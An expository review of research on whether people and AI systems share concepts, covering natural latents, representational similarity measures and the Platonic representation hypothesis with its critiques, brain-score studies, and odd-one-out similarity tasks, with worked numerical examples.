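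Learning from human writing also makes agreement between people and models harder to interpret. A language model that has the concept "planet" may only have learned astronomers' definition, which is no evidence that the concept reflects a natural division in the world. Learning from photographs has the same problem to a lesser degree, because people choose what to photograph and at what scale. Systems that learn without human examples provide better evidence. One example is AlphaZero's concept of check, though the rules of chess nearly supply that concept.

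### The conditions for a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell ask under what conditions the world alone would guarantee that one agent can translate another's concepts. They represent a concept as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity used in a model of the world to explain observations. They start from Quine's argument, because two models can make identical predictions with entirely different latent variables.

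Suppose two cameras photograph the same traffic light at the same moment, producing pictures X₁ and X₂. The light is red or green with equal probability, and each picture has its own random speckle. A person and an AI system have each learned a probabilistic model of such pairs, each with its own latent variable.

The theory assumes agreement on observables, which means that both models assign the same probability to every possible pair of pictures:

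P(X₁, X₂ | person's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | AI system's model)

The two agents may disagree about anything else in the world. They do have to divide what they see into the same two parts.

The theory also assumes mediation. A latent variable Λ mediates between the pictures if it accounts for everything they have in common, so that for someone who knows Λ, one picture reveals nothing more about the other:

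P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The colour of the light meets this condition because, once the colour is known, the only remaining variation in the pictures is speckle, which is independent between cameras. Colour combined with the first picture's speckle also mediates, but it includes detail that the explanation doesn't need.

Redundancy means that either picture is enough to work out the latent variable:

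Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the procedures that compute Λ from each picture. Colour is redundant in this sense, but the first camera's speckle isn't, because it doesn't appear in the second picture. A variable can also be redundant without mediating. If the light could also show amber, you could read "red or not red" from either picture, but it wouldn't explain all of their agreement.

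A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature (redundancy), and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk's molecules by examining those in a distant chunk (mediation).

### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

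The central theorem states that any mediator Λ determines any redundant variable Λ′, even if the two come from different agents' models.

To see why, suppose someone knew Λ but was still unsure of Λ′. They could learn Λ′ from the first picture. Since Λ′ is also a fact about the second picture, they would then know something about the second picture that they couldn't have learned from Λ. Mediation rules this out, so Λ must determine Λ′.

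Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem needs a version that tolerates error. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the argument using entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. With I for the information that two things share, the result is:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

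The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after learning Λ. The first term on the right is the mediation error, the part of the pictures' agreement that Λ does not explain. The other two terms are redundancy errors, and each is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing one picture. When all three are small, Λ nearly determines Λ′.

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains all its information. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. If a person and an AI system both use natural latents for the same pair of observations, each latent determines the other, so the two contain the same information.

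### When translation is guaranteed

The second theorem answers the question about translation. A person who doesn't know which mediator the AI system uses is guaranteed that their own latent variable is a function of the system's if, and only if, their own latent is natural.

The "if" direction follows from the first theorem. The person's latent is redundant and the system's latent is a mediator, so the system's latent determines the person's.

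The "only if" half can be shown with the crudest latent the system could have, the first picture itself. This counts as a mediator because someone who already has the first picture learns nothing more about the second by looking at the first again. The guarantee has to cover this case, so the person's latent must be a function of the first picture. The system could also use the second picture as its latent, so the person's latent must be a function of that too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

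The guarantee is only that the person's concept can be recovered from the system's latent, not the reverse. If the system's latent is colour plus speckle, for example, the speckle can't be recovered from the person's "red". For a person to understand everything in the system's latent, that latent would have to be natural too.

In the crude case, a system that merely stores the first picture satisfies the theorem. Someone could compute the colour from that picture, but the system doesn't group red lights together or use the grouping to decide anything. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but finding it may be as hard as building a classifier from scratch. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents.

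### What noise does to the traffic light

Now suppose the cameras are so poor that each shows the wrong colour 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Colour still mediates, because the errors are unrelated. But someone who sees one picture can no longer be sure of the colour, and their remaining uncertainty is:

−0.1 × log₂(0.1) − 0.9 × log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

They started with one bit of uncertainty, and a single picture resolves only a little over half of it. Redundancy therefore fails, so the guarantee no longer applies. An AI system could use the apparent colour in the first picture as its latent variable and still predict pairs of pictures well. Nobody could then recover the true colour from that variable with better than 90 per cent accuracy.

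More evidence in each place restores the concept. If each camera takes three pictures with independent errors, the uncertainty left after seeing one camera's pictures falls to about 0.14 bits. With nine pictures, it falls below 0.005 bits. Many ordinary properties resemble the nine-picture case. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which someone could work out from almost any small patch of a photograph.

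### Two batches of coin flips

In the paper's numerical example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then flips it another 1,000 times. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. For each batch she computes the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often.

The coin's bias is an exact mediator, because the batches are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is close to redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch usually has the same median, except when the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

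The general form of the theorem allows this error for both batches, so someone who knows the bias can have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Because the first batch's error is zero, the inequality above gives a tighter limit of 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so knowing the bias settles the median almost completely, as the theorem requires.

Neither the bias nor the median is a natural latent by itself. The bias isn't exactly redundant because two batches can't determine it exactly. The median doesn't mediate because if the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that the flips are "mostly heads" doesn't explain that agreement.

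### Would minds settle on natural latents?

The theorems show what follows if an agent uses a natural latent, but not that anything would push an agent to use one. Wentworth's slides present the stronger claim as the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which most human concepts summarise the information in one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same concepts.

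Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) illustrates the hypothesis with a box of gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. After a short time, the only information about the starting state that still helps to predict the gas is the quantities that collisions leave unchanged, such as the total energy. Because this explanation depends almost entirely on the gas rather than the mind observing it, a person, an alien and a superintelligence would all do best to keep track of the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

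Wentworth and Lorell add two reasons why learning might favour natural latents in general. A system that predicts one thing from another, but can pass only a little information between them, should tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system that has to work when some of its inputs are missing or faulty should tend to track what many inputs have in common. These arguments are plausible but not proofs. A large network may have room to store much more than the minimum, and an easier shortcut may do well enough in training. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that a network's internal concepts could in principle be totally different from a person's, but that this is unlikely.

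The gas is also a favourable example. A commenter on *The Plan* objected that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural for humans but less so for AI systems, because they depend on how a particular mind is built. The objection is strong if an AI system must have such concepts through its own experience, but weaker if it only has to model people, whose words and actions give plenty of redundant evidence of their affections. Evidence of how people use "love" now might still not show how they would apply it to a new case, which is the difficulty Miles raised about values.

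Researchers could test the hypothesis by estimating mediation and redundancy errors for a range of concepts and then training systems on unlabelled data. If the hypothesis is right, the systems should rediscover concepts with small errors far more often than concepts with large ones. If they rediscovered both kinds equally often, or neither, that would count against it.

### Where the guarantee runs out

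Many pairs of observations have no useful exact natural latent. If the observations are unrelated, one exists trivially, because there is no connection to explain. Otherwise, one exists only if some fact can be determined with certainty from each observation and nothing else connects them.

A little noise is enough to rule out an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) considers two observations of the same random bit, one of which is replaced with an independent random bit 1 per cent of the time. The two still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative variable can be determined with certainty from each observation alone. The post relates this to two older measures of what variables have in common. Gács and Körner's (1973) is how much common information can be extracted with certainty from each variable alone, and Wyner's (1975) is how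 complex a variable has to be to explain the whole correlation. When one observation is a copy of the other with a 10 per cent chance of a flip, Gács and Körner's measure is 0, the shared information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

The theory therefore depends on approximation, and approximations can be too easy to find. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, points out that two candidates are always available. One copies an observation, and the other is a constant, which amounts to having no concept at all. The constant is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is the information the observations share. For the traffic light with a 10 per cent error in each camera, that is 0.32 bits. The true colour has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits for each camera, so by this measure the constant is a better approximate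 natural latent than the colour. With nine pictures from each camera the ranking reverses, because the colour's errors fall almost to zero and the constant's rises to nearly one bit. A small error is therefore informative only when compared with the errors of these trivial candidates.

Even good evidence leaves some error for quantities that vary continuously. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) considers two people who each watch a long run of rolls of the same loaded die. The bias explains all the agreement between the runs. But each person would still learn something about it from the other's run, which would double their data and halve the variance of their estimate. That is worth about half a bit however long the runs are. The post proves an identity that holds for any two observations:

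sum of the redundancy errors = information in the concept − information the observations share + mediation error

Here the redundancy error is how much more the second observation would reveal about the concept once the first is known. A concept rich enough to explain all the agreement will usually contain more than the observations share, and the excess can't be inferred from at least one of the observations alone. A vaguer concept can be easier to share. In one of the post's examples, a concept that leaves 7 per cent of the agreement unexplained has a 40 per cent lower redundancy error.

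The paper concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. That is true in these models, but the error in bits is a poor measure of its practical importance. As runs get longer, the missing half bit concerns ever finer decimal places of the die's bias, and both people would still know that the die favours sixes.

Even a small difference in prediction can give two agents very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a cable that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, the other that the output is unrelated noise, and each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, and the second agent's is empty. One reader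 replied in the discussion that these agents have very different beliefs about the world, and that people and language models probably don't differ in this way. That seems right for dogs and traffic lights. It is less reassuring where an AI system has noticed a pattern that people take for noise. Its predictions would then be better than theirs and the theorem's first assumption would fail, so the guarantee is least useful for concepts that only machines have.

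Some of the mathematics is also unfinished. The theorems above require a latent that is at least approximately a function of each observation. A looser kind of natural latent may contain randomness of its own, and requires only that the second observation add no information about it once the first is known. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever the looser kind approximately exists, the stricter kind does too. An update to the web version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof and describes the problem as open. Jeremy Gillen and Harwood had found a mistake in a related result. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) replaces that result with a proof that measures error differently. The two main theorems don't depend on this work, but it affects how widely they apply.

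### Concepts that grow from a seed

The structure of the observations determines natural latents. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) starts instead from the fact that people keep revising their concepts. Greek astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star before they recognised both as one object, Venus. More recently, astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet.

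Hu treats an agent's whole experience as a long string of data and concepts as parts of it. The parts must fit together so that anyone who has all but one can reconstruct the missing one. Many ways of dividing up the data pass this test, so Hu compares them by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce each part. For a record A divided into parts B and C, the cost of the division is:

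excess information = K(B) + K(C) − K(A)

K stands for the length of that shortest program. If a record needs 100 bits and its two parts need 60 each, the division wastes 20 bits, perhaps because both parts repeat the same information. A division with less waste is more natural. Roughly speaking, new experience is added to whichever existing concept allows the shortest description of it. An unfamiliar fruit would be grouped with avocados if knowing about avocados made it easier to describe than knowing about pears did. Concepts grow, split and merge through many such steps.

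This leads to a different account of how two minds come to share a concept. A speaker can teach someone "avocado" with a few examples or a short description, without listing every avocado in the world, and the listener works out the rest from their own experience. Hu calls this small message a seed. A seed can be short when the listener has similar experience and already groups it in a similar way, so one line in a dictionary can connect "horse" to the Chinese word for it. For people who had never seen a horse, the speaker would have to describe its anatomy, its behaviour and how it differs from other animals.

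Wentworth and Lorell show when one agent's latent variable must be recoverable from another's, but not how a listener would find it. Hu describes how a listener could find it, but assumes that both parties use the same procedure to grow a concept from its seed. Shared biology and upbringing make that assumption reasonable between people, but getting a person and an AI system to use the same procedure is much of what conceptual alignment would have to achieve. Also, no program can compute K exactly, so any practical version of the procedure would depend on how well a particular system compresses data, and two systems might compress the same data differently.

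In these terms, the wolf classifier's training photographs were a seed that grew into the wrong concept. Hu's account suggests measuring how many examples a system needs before it applies a word to new cases as people do. The more the system's earlier experience resembles people's, the fewer examples it should need. If systems with experience very similar to people's still needed many examples, the cause would more likely be how those systems learn.

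## Comparing the internal representations of different systems

If the world leads learners to the same concepts, a language model and an image model should develop similar ones without copying each other. This is difficult to check directly because no two systems encode concepts in the same way. One network may represent a wolf with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other. Researchers therefore give both systems the same items and compare how each system arranges them. If both place huskies near wolves and cars near trucks, the arrangements agree in that respect, even if the numbers differ.

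### Three measures and a small example

Suppose system A represents each item with one number and system B with two.

| Item | Code in A | Code in B |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Wolf | 1 | (0, 3) |
| Car | 6 | (5, 3) |
| Truck | 9 | (3, 2) |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares systems by the distances between items. Researchers calculate the distance between every pair of items in each system, then rank these distances from shortest to longest.

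| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky–wolf | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Car–truck | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Wolf–car | 5 | 3 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Husky–car | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Wolf–truck | 8 | 5 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Husky–truck | 9 | 6 | 3.6 | 4 |

The score is the correlation between the two columns of ranks. The ranks differ by 1 for two pairs and by 2 for the other four, so the squared differences add up to 18. For six pairs, the standard formula gives:

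RSA = 1 − 6 × 18 / (6 × (6² − 1)) ≈ 0.49

A score of 1 would mean that both systems put the pairs in the same order, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how large the differences are. One first subtracts each system's average code, which turns A's codes into −4, −3, 2 and 5, and B's into (−2, −2), (−2, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the codes of every two items, and of each item with itself, then fills a four-by-four table for each system. In A, the entry for husky and car is −4 × 2 = −8. In B, one multiplies the first numbers, multiplies the second numbers and adds the results: (−2 × 3) + (−2 × 1) = −8. With K for A's table and L for B's, the score is:

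CKA = sum of (K × L) / (√(sum of K²) × √(sum of L²)) = 674 / (54 × 20.2) ≈ 0.62

Mutual nearest neighbours is the simplest of the measures. For each item, it finds the k nearest other items in each system and calculates the share that appear in both lists, then averages these shares over all items. The husky and the wolf are each other's nearest neighbours in both systems, as are the car and the truck, so the score with k = 1 is 1.

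The same two systems therefore score 0.49, 0.62 or 1, depending on the measure. The neighbour score depends only on which items are nearest, not on how near they are, so it misses that A places the car closer to the animals while B places the truck closer. The RSA score reflects this difference, but it uses only the order of the distances. If both vehicles in A were 100 units further from the animals, that order would stay the same, and so would the RSA and neighbour scores. CKA would rise to 0.83, because the gap between animals and vehicles would dominate A's arrangement and is already the main difference in B's. Rotating an arrangement or enlarging it evenly changes none of the scores.

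### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and models that learn from enough of either should recover the same underlying reality.

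Part of the evidence came from 78 vision models, which the researchers grouped by how many of 19 standard image tasks each did well. They then took 1,000 photographs of places and compared which 10 others were closest to each photograph in each model's representation. The models that did well on most of the tasks resembled one another more than the weak models did.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The vision models processed the pictures and the language models only the captions. Each layer of a network has its own representation, and nobody knew in advance which layers would match, so the researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But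 the scores reached only about 0.16, which means that fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The researchers left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or a poor match.

They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. Some common training methods teach a model to recognise which observations occur close together in time. For two events a and b, a perfect learner of this kind arrives at:

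similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

The fraction measures how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, pictures occur together as often as the matching descriptions do. A model of pictures and a model of descriptions would then learn the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. A picture has many possible captions, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions raised the scores, which suggests that missing information explains part of the gap. They also note that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, and that these systems run on similar hardware, so some of the convergence may reflect how people build AI rather than how the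 world is.

They first measured similarity with CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They then compared only which items each model represents as most similar, reasoning that it may not matter exactly how similar a model finds unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That reason is sensible, but the new measure narrows the claim of a shared model of reality to agreement about which things are closely alike. The trend is also weaker evidence because they chose this measure after finding that CKA barely showed it.

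### Why larger models can score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations have nothing in common.

One cause is width, which is how many numbers each code contains. When random codes contain many more numbers than there are items, each item resembles itself far more than it resembles any other. Both CKA tables then have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike. CKA's chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items. In simulations with unrelated wide codes, the score approached 0.8.

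The other cause is depth. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 30 layers each have 900. The highest of 900 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100, even if every score is due to chance.

Width hardly affects neighbour overlap. If two representations are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbours in one has a chance of k in n − 1 of being on the other's list, because there are n − 1 other items to choose from. The expected overlap is therefore:

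chance level = k / (n − 1)

For k = 10 and n = 1,000, this is 10/999, or about 0.01. Searching over many layers still raises the highest score with any measure.

### The shuffling test

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calculating the result the same procedure would give if there were no relationship, a method they call null calibration.

1. Calculate the score with the items correctly matched, so that one system's husky goes with the other's husky.
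2. Shuffle the items in one system, so that its code for a husky might be compared with the other's code for a truck, and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat this at least 200 times, then sort all the scores, including the original. The threshold is the score 95 per cent of the way up the list.
4. Set the corrected score to zero if the original does not exceed the threshold. Otherwise, calculate (original − threshold) / (1 − threshold), so that a perfect match still scores 1.

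For example, an original score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If the researchers report the highest score over all layers, they must also find the highest score over all layers after each shuffle. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, which keeps the layers consistent with one another.

In the husky example, there are 24 ways to match A's four items with B's. In eight of them, the husky–wolf and car–truck pairs still match pairs in the other system, so the overlap is 1. In the other 16, it is 0. The average is one third, as k/(n − 1) predicts. A perfect score occurs by chance one time in three, so four items are far too few for the perfect neighbour score to be meaningful.

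Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures as the original study. Before correction, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. After correction, the correlation was 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic increase with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85 after correction. A version of CKA that concentrates on short distances showed no agreement after correction, so the models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

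They therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared overall arrangement. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two identical arrangements would also have identical neighbourhoods. They present the missing global trend as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not as proof that there is none.

### How fine the agreement is

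Neighbours in a small collection needn't be very alike. An item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1 per cent, and a car's nearest neighbour in two models may be another vehicle only because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items. In a collection that size, the car's nearest neighbour in a vision model may be another car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall was not just a failure of the measure.

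When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 per cent at every size, the agreement between pictures and text was stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Sharing broad categories would be enough to tell dogs from trucks, though perhaps not huskies from wolves. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the text doesn't fully explain the difference.

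The link with capability also looks weaker in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 older and recent language models with the same vision model. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' results less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on tests of common sense and text prediction, but many recent models already score near the top of these.

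In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why neighbours could match when distances don't. They suppose that each item has a few attributes out of a very large number, and that models agree on which attributes an item has but give them different weights. A husky and a wolf share so many attributes that they are close together under almost any weights, while the distance between a husky and a truck depends much more on the weights. They extracted such attributes from a range of models and found that these often matched better across pictures and text than the full representations did. They also doubt that chance accounts for all of the effect of width. Wider models have more room to keep attributes separate, which could make their representations more alike than chance alone would.

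### Did global convergence disappear?

"Local" and "global" measures often differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap records only which items are related, whereas CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) therefore tests a global measure that ignores the strength of these relations. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. It then counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap generally increased with model size and passed the shuffling test in all 204 pairs of models.

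They next required the lengths of the shared links to agree. Under a moderately strict rule, a link whose length differed by 10 per cent between the models counted as about 0.4 of a link. Agreement fell to 35 per cent of its former level for trees and 39 per cent for neighbours. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

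*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied to all of these studies in October. It points out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the husky example, both trees link the husky to the wolf and the car to the truck. They differ only in the link that joins the animals to the vehicles, which is the global part. Among real vision and language models, about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence of global agreement.

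Their argument about CKA is more important because it suggests that the correction itself may have removed the global trend. CKA's chance level varies from layer to layer. When researchers shuffle the items and take the highest score over all layers, that score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, even if the real match is in another layer.

Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.5 and a larger model's scores 0.6, and the chance level at both layers is 0.2. After correction for chance, the small model scores 0.375 and the larger one 0.5. But if another layer of the larger model has a chance level of 0.4, and the correction uses that level as the threshold, the larger model's corrected score drops to 0.33 and it appears to match less well than the small one.

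Shi and colleagues found that thresholds followed the highest chance level in four families of language models. The figures below are correlations between a language model's size and its CKA score, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

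The corrected trend kept its direction in all four families when the layer was fixed in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network. A version of CKA designed to have a chance level of zero also kept its trend.

These results reopen the question of global convergence without settling it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to rule out chance. Correcting each pair of layers before taking the highest score should have avoided the problem, but it also reversed the trend in LLaMA-1, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Preparing the data differently had an even larger effect. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, leaving out a step that limits unusually large values reversed the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap. The shuffling test remains a good way to tell whether any match exceeds chance, but its corrected scores are less reliable for ranking models of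 different sizes. A trend would be better evidence for global convergence if it appeared across many model families, at layers chosen in advance, and didn't depend on how the data was prepared.

### What a representation is about

Even a perfect score would not show what the matching representations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. We would naturally say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes a mistake. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and on that reading there is no mistake. Correlation alone can't show which reading is correct, or whether the state is about the dog or the pattern of light that reaches the eye.

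Comparing two systems doesn't solve Fodor's problem, since both may correlate with the same wrong thing. Two classifiers trained on the photographs of wolves in snow could have nearly identical representations, with both tracking snow instead of wolves. Landau and Keren see a practical version of their concern in Gröger and colleagues' finding that larger models can appear to agree by chance. The shuffling test wouldn't solve Fodor's problem, though, because the two snow detectors really do agree.

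Landau and Keren look at what a representation does to determine what it represents. According to one family of theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and evolution gave it that function because the tracking helped the animal succeed. AI models didn't evolve, but on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, learning and a record of success can establish functions too. On this view, researchers would have to find out how later parts of a model use a representation and which uses lead to success or failure, neither of which similarity scores measure.

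The objection is strongest against the claim that models are discovering the structure of reality. Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis also has a more modest reading, that models only come to share a statistical model of their observations. The modest reading isn't enough for conceptual alignment, because it matters whether "wolf" refers to the animal or the snow.

### Comparisons with brain recordings

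Unlike the scores so far, comparisons with brain recordings involve people. They also test the Platonic hypothesis, because if brains and models are both recovering the same reality, better models should resemble brains more. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

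In 22 of the studies, people and a model received the same material, such as a recorded story. The researchers then fitted a linear formula that predicts the brain's responses from the model's representation. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is the "brain score". The formula can use the helpful parts of the model's representation and ignore the rest, so a model can have a high brain score and still make many distinctions that the brain doesn't. A few studies used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which is stricter because the similarities between items in the model have to match those in the brain.

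Several studies found that larger language models predicted brain activity better. Lin and colleagues tested how much of this was due to what the models had learned by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. Once they controlled for width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain about as well as models trained on billions. The evidence supports some overlap between brains and language models, but it is mixed on whether scale drives that overlap. López-Cardona and colleagues go further, concluding that the evidence as a whole supports the Platonic hypothesis.

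A brain score is also weak evidence of agreement on particular concepts, because it averages over a whole story. A model could predict the brain's responses well overall and still differ from people about the few words that matter most for an instruction.

### Why two models can agree with each other but not with people

Models often learn from similar data by similar methods, so they can share mistakes as well as insights. Koepke and colleagues found that when six language models from different families used captions alone to order pictures of the same kind of thing, their orderings were almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The language models agreed clearly less with vision models. Adding another language model would have made the consensus look stronger without making it any more likely that people share it.

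Agreement doesn't carry over reliably from one pair of systems to another either. Suppose two models' distances have an RSA score of 0.9 with each other, and the first model's have a score of 0.5 with people's. The second model's score with people could be as low as:

0.9 × 0.5 − √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.07

Its score could also be much higher. Only a comparison with people, such as one based on their own similarity judgements, would show which is the case.

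## Comparing how people and AI sort, define and apply concepts

A simple way to compare a model with people is to show both the same three objects and ask which is the odd one out. Their answers show which objects each treats as alike, so researchers don't have to match the numbers inside a network to anything inside a person's head. Other tests involve looking for a particular human concept inside the model, or asking the model to define a concept and then apply it.

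### The odd-one-out task

Many of these studies use THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed online workers three unlabelled photographs at a time and asked which object was least like the other two. Choosing the odd one out means choosing the most similar pair, and the third object affects what counts as similar. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but pair the milk with wine if wine replaces the table, because both are drinks. With other objects, they might pair the tomato with lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because both can be thrown.

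The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion triples, far too many to ask about. Zheng and colleagues collected 1.45 million answers and fitted a statistical model to predict the rest. The model describes each object by its scores on 49 dimensions, such as how food-like it is. Nobody chooses the dimensions in advance. The fitting procedure finds the scores that best predict people's answers, and researchers then look at the highest-scoring objects to work out what each dimension means. To get the similarity S of two objects, one multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results. The probability that people choose objects i and j as the closest pair, when the third object is k, is then:

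P(i, j) = exp(S(i, j)) / [exp(S(i, j)) + exp(S(i, k)) + exp(S(j, k))]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "sledging". A husky scores 1 on both, a wolf scores 2 and 0, and a sledge scores 0 and 1.

| Closest pair | Similarity | exp(similarity) | Probability | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky–wolf | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | Sledge |
| Husky–sledge | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | Wolf |
| Wolf–sledge | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | Husky |

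Only the differences between similarities matter, so adding 5 to all three would not change the probabilities. Doubling them would raise the highest probability to 0.87. The formula treats the remaining variation as chance, whether it comes from one person being inconsistent or from different people disagreeing.

Many vision models can't answer questions, so researchers infer their choices from how they represent pictures. For each set of three pictures, they calculate the dot product of the model's representations for each pair and treat the pair with the highest result as the model's choice. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* defines a model's accuracy as the share of these sets for which the model's choice matches the human one.

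### How much agreement is possible

In the husky example, someone who always predicts "sledge" will be right about 67 per cent of the time, and no other prediction does better. Zheng and colleagues estimated this ceiling for real triples by putting each question to at least 20 people. On average, 67.3 per cent of people gave the most common answer. Their fitted model predicted 63.7 per cent of answers correctly, close to the ceiling.

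If two people each choose with the probabilities in the table, they give the same answer only 51 per cent of the time (0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09²). A model that always gives the most popular answer would agree with a random person 67 per cent of the time, which is the highest rate possible because no answer is more popular. This higher agreement would not mean that the model understands huskies better than people do.

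A raw score for agreement between people and AI is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* reports that people and OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same odd-one-out choice for 47 per cent of triples of materials, compared with 33 per cent by chance. That score would be close to human level if two people agreed 51 per cent of the time, but poor if they agreed 80 per cent of the time.

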